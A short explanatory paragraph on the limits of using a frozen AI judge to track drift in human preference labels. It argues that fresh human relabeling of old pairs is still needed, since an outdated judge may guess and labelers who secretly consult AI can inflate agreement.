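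A frozen AI judge can still become outdated. A two-year-old model may be unable to follow the reasoning in a new model's answer, so its choices on current pairs could be close to guesses. If labelers secretly consult an AI system, their agreement with the judge may rise while their labels reflect less human judgment. A team that uses an AI judge to monitor drift therefore still needs people to relabel some old pairs, since only new human labels can show whether human preferences have changed.
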